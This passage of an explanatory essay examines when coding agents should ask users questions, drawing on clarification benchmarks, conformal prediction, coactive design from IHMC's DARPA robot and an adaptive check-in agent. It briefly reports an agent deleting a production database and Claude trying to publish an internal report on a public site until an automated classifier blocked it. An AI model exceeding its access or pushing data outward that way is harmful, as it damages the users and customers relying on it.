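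Suppose the agent has an even chance of guessing the time zone correctly, a wrong guess means an hour of rework, and her answer prevents the mistake nine times out of ten. Asking saves 0.5 × 60 × 0.9 = 27 minutes on average and takes perhaps two. The question is well worth asking under the same rule that counts against many permission prompts.

Experiments suggest that answers can help a great deal. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write vaguer versions of 500 real software problems. Coding agents then tried to solve these, either alone or after questioning a simulated user who had the full description. Being able to ask improved results by up to 74%. With questions allowed, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full description.

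*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 projects based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, and then built the software without further help. The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects.

The researchers also tested two weaker models in two other conditions, one without a client to ask and one with the complete requirements from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without a client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39%, and 71%, respectively. For both models, asking closed more than half of the gap between working without a client and having the complete requirements.

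These gains probably overstate how much asking helps in everyday work. The missing information included details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. Without them, even well-written software could fail the tests. The client was a language model that had been given every requirement and always replied, and a second model checked its answers. A real client may be too busy to answer or may not have decided what they want.

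An agent can get an answer and still misunderstand it. Li and colleagues later quizzed each agent on the requirements. The agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements wrong among those the client had fully explained during the conversation. When an agent got a requirement wrong in the quiz, its software was much more likely to fail the tests for that requirement. A programmer could catch some of these misunderstandings by having the agent state its interpretation before it begins.

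Asking more questions does not always help, either. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found in *Asking What Matters* that missing information cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. But results often levelled off or got worse as the agent asked more questions, possibly because irrelevant answers distracted it. They trained a small model to ask for information that was likely to matter and that users could realistically give. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

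Error messages and details about how to implement the solution seemed to help the agent most, though the ranking was uncertain. People are more likely to be able to answer questions about what they can see. A user can usually report which web address appears in an error message, but probably can't describe the state of a cache, where a program stores data for reuse.

### Do agents know when to ask?

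The instructions in *SWE-Clar* required agents to clarify important details, but an agent that has to decide for itself may not ask at all. In *Ambig-SWE*, models almost never asked unless the instructions encouraged it. When a neutral instruction allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete tasks and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the complete ones. When the researchers stressed that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%.

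Other models responded very differently. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, however strongly the instructions encouraged it to. Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of the complete tasks when encouraged, so its questions were almost useless for telling whether it needed help. These models are old, and telling an agent to "ask more" may work better with current ones.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test of this judgement in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They added several "blockers" to each of 300 coding and database tasks, which were missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent could not work out alone. A database task might ask for the number of quick pit stops in a race without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person questions at any time, and had to resolve every blocker to pass.

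The table compares the best-performing model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, with the two models from *SWE-Clar*. For Claude, a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Test and model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| *HiL-Bench* databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39.3% | 90.7% |
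| *HiL-Bench* coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9.4% | 69.1% |

(Elsewhere, the *HiL-Bench* paper gives slightly different best results with questions allowed, 38% for databases and 12% for coding.)

The scoring partly explains the large drop. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so fairly good judgement could still produce a low pass rate. But on coding tasks, Claude found only 35% of the blockers, and the other models did little better or worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 27%.

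Trinh and colleagues also measured precision, the share of an agent's questions that were about a real blocker. They combined it with recall, the share of blockers the agent asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

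Claude's precision on coding tasks was 26%, so it asked almost four questions for each relevant one. If the programmer spends two minutes on each question, she spends nearly eight minutes for each relevant one. Some of the "irrelevant" questions may have been sensible, though, because the simulated person only answered questions about the blockers the researchers had put in.

In many of the failures Trinh and colleagues examined, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking. The GPT models more often failed to notice that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong belief.

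Choosing when to ask is also difficult. *SWE-Clar* has agents ask everything before they begin, which suits a programmer who will be away while the agent works. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, Li and colleagues found that 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but still leaves many requirements for later. In one *HiL-Bench* test on databases, Claude found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the data but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will probably miss those that arise from the work.

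Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model found more blockers, asked more precise questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with coding, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about. *CONTRA* (2026) instead looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves and filters out the rest. On a test of programming problems, it identified necessary questions better than Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenHands.

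### Estimating the risk

Using the rule requires an estimate of p, and agents are not always good at judging their own chances. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a similar rule for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. It works only if the weaker model's confidence matches how often it succeeds. If the model is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time, it will keep working when it should ask. The paper leaves open whether current models' confidence is accurate enough.

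Robotics researchers had earlier found a way to limit errors without trusting the model's confidence directly. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The researchers used 400 example situations with known answers to choose a cut-off score. The robot acts if only one option passes the cut-off and asks for help otherwise.

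This method, called conformal prediction, lets the user choose how often the robot should succeed, and the robot then asks as often as it needs to reach that rate. It needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives. The success rate is guaranteed even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but only if new situations resemble the examples and people answer correctly. The method also treats all failures alike, whether the robot chooses the wrong drink or sets fire to the microwave, so the success rate alone isn't enough to decide when the robot should ask.

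The loss, L, can be just as hard to estimate. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). The scale ranks harms but doesn't convert them into minutes. Turan assumed that letting through an action that should be blocked was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt. Before he added fatigue, the best policy in his model was therefore to send nearly everything for review, though he notes that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

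People may not agree on which actions are wrong. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a team with both kinds of people would have trouble agreeing on a value for p.

Errors in these estimates matter most for rare, irreversible losses. Suppose a command has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying records that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild. The expected loss is six minutes, the same as in the first example, so with c = 0.8 and k = 2 minutes the agent should ask. But if the real chance is ten times lower, a question saves only half a minute and isn't worth asking, while if it is ten times higher, a question saves 48 minutes. To be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 10,000, the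 programmer would need to see about 30,000 similar commands without a disaster.

Six minutes is also only an average. Almost every time, she would lose nothing, but once in a long while she would lose 1,000 hours of work. A large company might be able to absorb that loss, but a small one might not survive it, and customers whose records disappear never agreed to the risk. It is therefore reasonable to be more careful with such actions than the average loss alone would justify.

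Asking before an irreversible action may not be enough, either. If reviewers miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, most of the risk remains. For some actions, Anthropic has therefore removed the option of approving a prompt. It designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a programmer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

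## Can an agent be easy to follow and redirect without asking more often?

When a coding agent asks the programmer a question, it usually has to wait for her answer. It can keep working if it instead posts a notice, keeps a record she can open when she likes, or lets her correct it at any moment.

A question takes her attention even if she has nothing to add. A notice takes less attention, but she may dismiss it without thinking. A record does not interrupt her, so she may not read it until the wrong invoices have gone out. Records therefore work best for choices she can change later, and questions for choices that only she can make or that nobody can undo.

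### Approving a plan or each action

Questions also differ in how much they cover. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. It does not say how many plans it counted or over what period.

A programmer who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found a mistake in it. She might want a smaller change, prefer to start with a different module, or have remembered something she forgot to mention. People who ask for a plan probably also expect to discuss it. To test whether plans help people catch mistakes, researchers could put the same wrong time zone in a plan for some programmers and in one of forty prompts for others, then count how many in each group noticed.

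The two percentages are also hard to compare because a job may have one plan but many prompts. If the programmer refused 3% of forty prompts, and each refusal was independent of the others, she would refuse at least one prompt in 70% of such jobs:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

So people may object at least as often per job when they approve each action. The advantage of a plan is that people can object before the agent has edited thirty files based on a wrong guess.

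But she can only approve what the agent expects to do. If tests show halfway through that the plan won't work, the agent can no longer infer much from her approval about what she wants. She needs some way to learn that the plan has changed.

### Working out what each step needs

Coactive design, a method from Johnson and colleagues, helps designers decide where people need this kind of information or control. Designers first break a job into steps and list the knowledge, skills and resources each step requires. For each step, they judge whether the agent can do it reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all. They also judge whether a person could make the step possible, more reliable or more efficient. Then they swap the roles and ask how the agent could help the person.

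They decide only then what each party must be able to see, predict and change. For example, a robot that the roboticist T. W. Fong described in 2001 could avoid obstacles but sometimes could not tell whether it could drive over them. A person could tell from a picture, so she had to be able to see the obstacle (observability), her answer had to affect the robot's route (directability), and she had to be able to count on the robot to notify her before it went on (predictability). The robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, it decided for itself.

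In an early statement of the method, Johnson and colleagues point out that both the helper and the recipient need certain abilities. Even a person with an excellent view of the terrain can't help a robot navigate unless its navigation software accepts outside guidance.

A rough analysis of the billing upgrade might look like this:

| Step | Who can do it | What the other can add | What the step needs |
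|---|---|---|---|
| Find every call to the library | The agent, fairly reliably | The programmer remembers a script in another folder | A list of calls that she can add to |
| Choose a time zone for old dates | Only the programmer | The agent can count the invoices affected | A question before the first edit |
| Edit thirty files | The agent | She knows which files a colleague is changing | A running summary, the next file, and a pause button |
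| Run the tests | The agent | Very little | A result that she can look up |
| Release the new version | Either, with some risk | Each can check the other's work | Her approval, and a way to restore the old version |

Two of the five steps need an answer from her. For the other three, she needs information she can look up or a way to step in, which more permission prompts would not give her.

The last part of the method is to check how each new feature affects the rest of the job. For example, a script that runs several steps at once can remove the moment when a person used to notice a mistake. Johnson and colleagues learned this from their own robot.

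### A robot that operators could pause and correct

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a competition from 2012 to 2015 to encourage the development of disaster-response robots. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and several of his colleagues worked, entered a team that used coactive design.

The first round took place in a simulator. Twenty-six teams from eight countries each controlled a humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot. Every signal took at least half a second to get through. DARPA also limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC decided to accept a penalty for sending more data if the extra data helped the operator and robot work together.

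The operator could watch live video and view a three-dimensional model of the robot's surroundings from any angle. The model mattered when the robot picked up the hose, because its hand hid the hose from its camera. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose in the model to show where it was. If the virtual hose drifted away from the sensor data, she could see that the robot had misjudged the hose's position, and she corrected the error by dragging the virtual hose back.

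Before moving an arm, the operator could drag a virtual copy of it into place. The copy turned green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not. Operators used these virtual arms for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs. They controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues believe the team would have failed three of the runs without that option.

The team first tried to automate the grasp with a recorded script. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator could not correct it once the script had started. After many failures, the team let her play the script one step at a time and preview each movement. But when she saw that a movement would be wrong, she could only abandon the script, so the team then let her change, repeat or skip steps as well.

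Operators used about ten scripts per run in the competition, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, operators paused scripts nine times per run to check the robot's work and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the operators recovered from all eight.

IHMC won the round with 52 of 60 possible points, while the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so IHMC's lead did not come from falling less often. This fits IHMC's view that its strength was recovering from problems.

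The method favoured human involvement for some tasks and automation for others. With a half-second delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put much of its effort into making the robot walk reliably by itself. An operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't spend time automating that task.

### Why the result doesn't isolate the cause

IHMC then came second in two rounds with physical robots. In the final, its robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The team's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), gives several other reasons for its success. The team had developed good walking software and could restart parts of its system without making the robot fail. It practised several times a day for about two weeks before the final. During the final, a co-pilot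 read from a checklist of earlier mistakes while two other people planned the run.

Any of these could have contributed to the results, and the competition had no comparison team with IHMC's robot, software and training but a worse interface. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the team's paper on the final, acknowledges that the schedule limited extensive experiments. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer could have produced the same features without their method.

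Other teams' results do not settle the matter either. According to The Robot Report, the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a method similar to IHMC's, while the winner, KAIST from South Korea, used custom software designed for low bandwidth. At most, the competition shows that a team can do very well with an automated robot that people can see, pause and correct.

IHMC has continued to build on the approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) treats coactive design as one of the foundations of a newer control system and lists observability, predictability and directability among its desired qualities. Calvert was the team's co-pilot in the final, so his choice shows that people who knew the method well still found it useful, but it is not independent evidence that the method works better than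 others.

### Looking takes time too

The simulated robot was easy to follow and redirect, but it took a lot of attention. In an average hose run, the operator changed the viewing angle 34 times, in addition to the nine pauses and seven corrections. A run lasted at most 30 minutes, so that is at least one of these actions every 36 seconds on average. This is acceptable when a team has one robot and a prize to win, but a programmer with her own feature to write would find it exhausting.

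Reading records takes time too. If she spends a minute reading the agent's running summary every five minutes, a 45-minute run takes nine minutes of reading, more than the about seven minutes that forty quick approvals would take. But unlike with approvals, she can check the summary less often when she is busy or the agent is doing something routine.

IJtsma and Hargis (2026), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, argue that designers should treat this coordination as work in its own right. People have to monitor one another, anticipate what others will do, and make their own actions easy to follow. People tend to choose less demanding ways to coordinate when they are busy. IJtsma and Hargis criticise coactive design for not modelling this work or how it changes over time. Even if every step has a sensible display, five displays could need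 attention in the same minute. Their alternative is a modelling tool, which they demonstrate on a disaster-robotics case but have not shown to produce better teams.

More detail does not necessarily help, either. The study Woods cited in his talk found that explanations from an AI system did not improve joint performance, and the crew in Norman's fuel-leak case overlooked a control wheel in plain view. The IHMC team also missed a problem in the final. It had built colour warnings for joints near their limits into its interface for an earlier round, and it knew how to adjust the robot's posture to keep the ankle from reaching its limit on a step down. But on one step, the operators did not realise in time that they needed the adjustment, and the robot fell backwards.

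In such a case, a person reading from a checklist may help more than another number on the screen. IHMC reports that its co-pilot data showed many failures could be avoided this way. But this takes up a second person's attention, so it reduces errors by increasing the interaction burden.

Operators can also manage with less information. Because of the data limits in the simulator, IHMC moved towards an interface that showed operators only what they needed for the task, and the team found that operators could control the robot efficiently even when it had little autonomy.

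### An agent that learns when to check in

The right amount of information and interruption also depends on the person. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. The sample is small, and people who say they prefer milestone check-ins may not supervise well with them, but the answers suggest that many experienced users want some check-ins without constant prompts.

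Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to confirming everything at the end.

They built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. A user can set firm rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and the software enforces these whatever the language model decides. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, the kind of change, the model's confidence, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the features, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

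score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig approved actions without comment if they scored above 0.90. It also approved those that scored between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them for the user to inspect afterwards. It stopped to ask the user only about actions that scored below 0.20. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each user decision, so several approvals make it less likely to ask about similar actions. The user can withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting the rest.

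The middle band is most relevant here because it replaces a question with something the user can look up. Hedwig also explains each check-in and reports whether it came from the rules and scores or from the model's own uncertainty. If most check-ins came from the rules, the user could loosen those rules.

The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that involved 11 file changes. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, gave Hedwig 20 simulated past decisions for each, and gave Claude Code written instructions with the same preferences. Another language model then judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve.

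| Developer and agent | Check-ins judged necessary | Check-ins made | Necessary ones made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Cautious, Claude Code with instructions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Claude Code with instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedwig was better for the cautious developer, and Claude Code was better for the permissive one. Hedwig adapted, but only from six check-ins to four, and the permissive developer needed none. Hedwig keeps some checks by design, such as those on changes to how other programs use the code.

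The comparison was only an illustration, with one run of each version and no real users. Hedwig began with a history of decisions, while Claude Code had only its instructions, and the researchers did not count Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Nobody tested whether developers would read the actions Hedwig lists for later.

According to the paper's explanation of its figures, the weights learned from past decisions made Hedwig more likely to approve risky kinds of change for the cautious developer and less likely for the permissive one, the opposite of what each wanted. Elsewhere the paper interprets the same kind of figure the other way round, so this may be a labelling mistake. Either way, users would have trouble checking from its weights what such a system had learned about them.

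Hedwig also has to interpret approvals that developers may give because they are tired. Salerno and colleagues raised this problem for any agent that learns from its user's clicks. Hedwig partly accounts for how carefully a developer reviews changes, but the evaluation did not test whether that is enough.

### What products combine

Most products already have several ways to control an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) reviews 21 products as they stood in April. Sixteen let users limit what an agent can access, 15 ask for approval while it works, and 14 accept written policies about what it may do.

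Wang and colleagues give these totals without a count of the combinations, but some products must have more than one. With 16 products in one group and 15 in another, at least 10 of the 21 must be in both:

16 + 15 − 21 = 10

By the same reasoning, at least nine combine limits with written policies, at least eight combine approval with written policies, and at least three have all three. The real numbers could be much higher.

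These combinations matter because Wang and colleagues judge that no single mechanism offers strong protection with little effort from users. Approving actions takes a lot of effort, and written policies are either hard to write or depend on a language model to follow them. Limits take moderate effort, but users tend to widen them by clicking "always allow", and products offer no systematic way to narrow them again. An agent that works freely inside firm limits and asks only when it reaches them could avoid some of these weaknesses. However, the review rates each mechanism's effort and protection by judgement and does not measure how well any combination works.

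Wang and colleagues also found no product that automatically checks an agent's actions against what the user intended. But Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had released as a preview in March, makes that kind of comparison. Perhaps the researchers defined the category more narrowly or examined an earlier version. Their argument that companies have all settled on human control is weaker now that automated approval is the default for many Claude Code users.

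None of the review's five categories covers activity records, pause buttons or undo. The review therefore shows how many products let users set or approve what an agent may do, but not how many are easy to follow and redirect.

### Undo as a substitute for asking

The programmer has less reason to approve an agent's actions beforehand if she can easily reverse its mistakes. She can do this by returning to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the work. A bounded workspace, such as a separate copy of the code with test data, keeps the agent's changes away from customers until she accepts them.

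The rule for when to ask shows how much this can help. In the earlier example, an agent got 1% of actions wrong, each error took 600 minutes to repair, the programmer caught 80% of errors when asked, and a question took two minutes. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the average loss from an error is more than 250 minutes:

2 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 250

Now suppose she can undo an error in 10 minutes, but only if she notices it before the work goes live. Let d be the chance that she does. The average loss becomes

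d × 10 + (1 − d) × 600

If she notices 90% of errors in time, the average loss is 69 minutes and the agent should not ask. If she notices only half, the average loss is 305 minutes and asking is worthwhile again. The break-even point is noticing about 59% of errors in time. Undo can therefore replace many questions, but only if she can tell when something has gone wrong, for instance from a good summary or a failing test.

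A checkpoint must also include any work the programmer would want restored. Version control can restore only the changes she has saved to the project's history. Claude Code's auto mode therefore shows its classifier whether a project has unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. Hedwig does not yet consider reversibility when it scores an action, so it could ask about an edit that is easy to undo and approve one that isn't.

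A boundary also has to separate the agent from the live systems it could damage. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live systems. If the billing agent's "test" folder contains a working password for the real invoice database, working in a separate copy of the code does little to protect the invoices.

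Returning to a checkpoint cannot undo every effect. Restoring the old billing code does not remove a wrong invoice from a customer's inbox, though the company can send a correction. Replacing a leaked password stops people from using it again, but doesn't undo what they have already done with it. If someone has copied leaked customer data, the company can't undo the leak.

An action's form may not show whether it can be undone. Anthropic notes that sending code to a shared repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can see the destination. In one case inside the company, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do. The two uploads would have looked much alike in a list of commands, but strangers could have copied the report from the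 public site.

Sometimes an agent can postpone the irreversible part of a task. The billing agent could place its first batch of invoices in a queue that goes out the next morning, so the programmer has an afternoon to open a few and check the dates. She can cancel the batch if she finds a mistake, but she doesn't have to approve each invoice. The delay has to be long enough for her to look. If nobody is likely to look before morning, the agent should ask before it sends anything.
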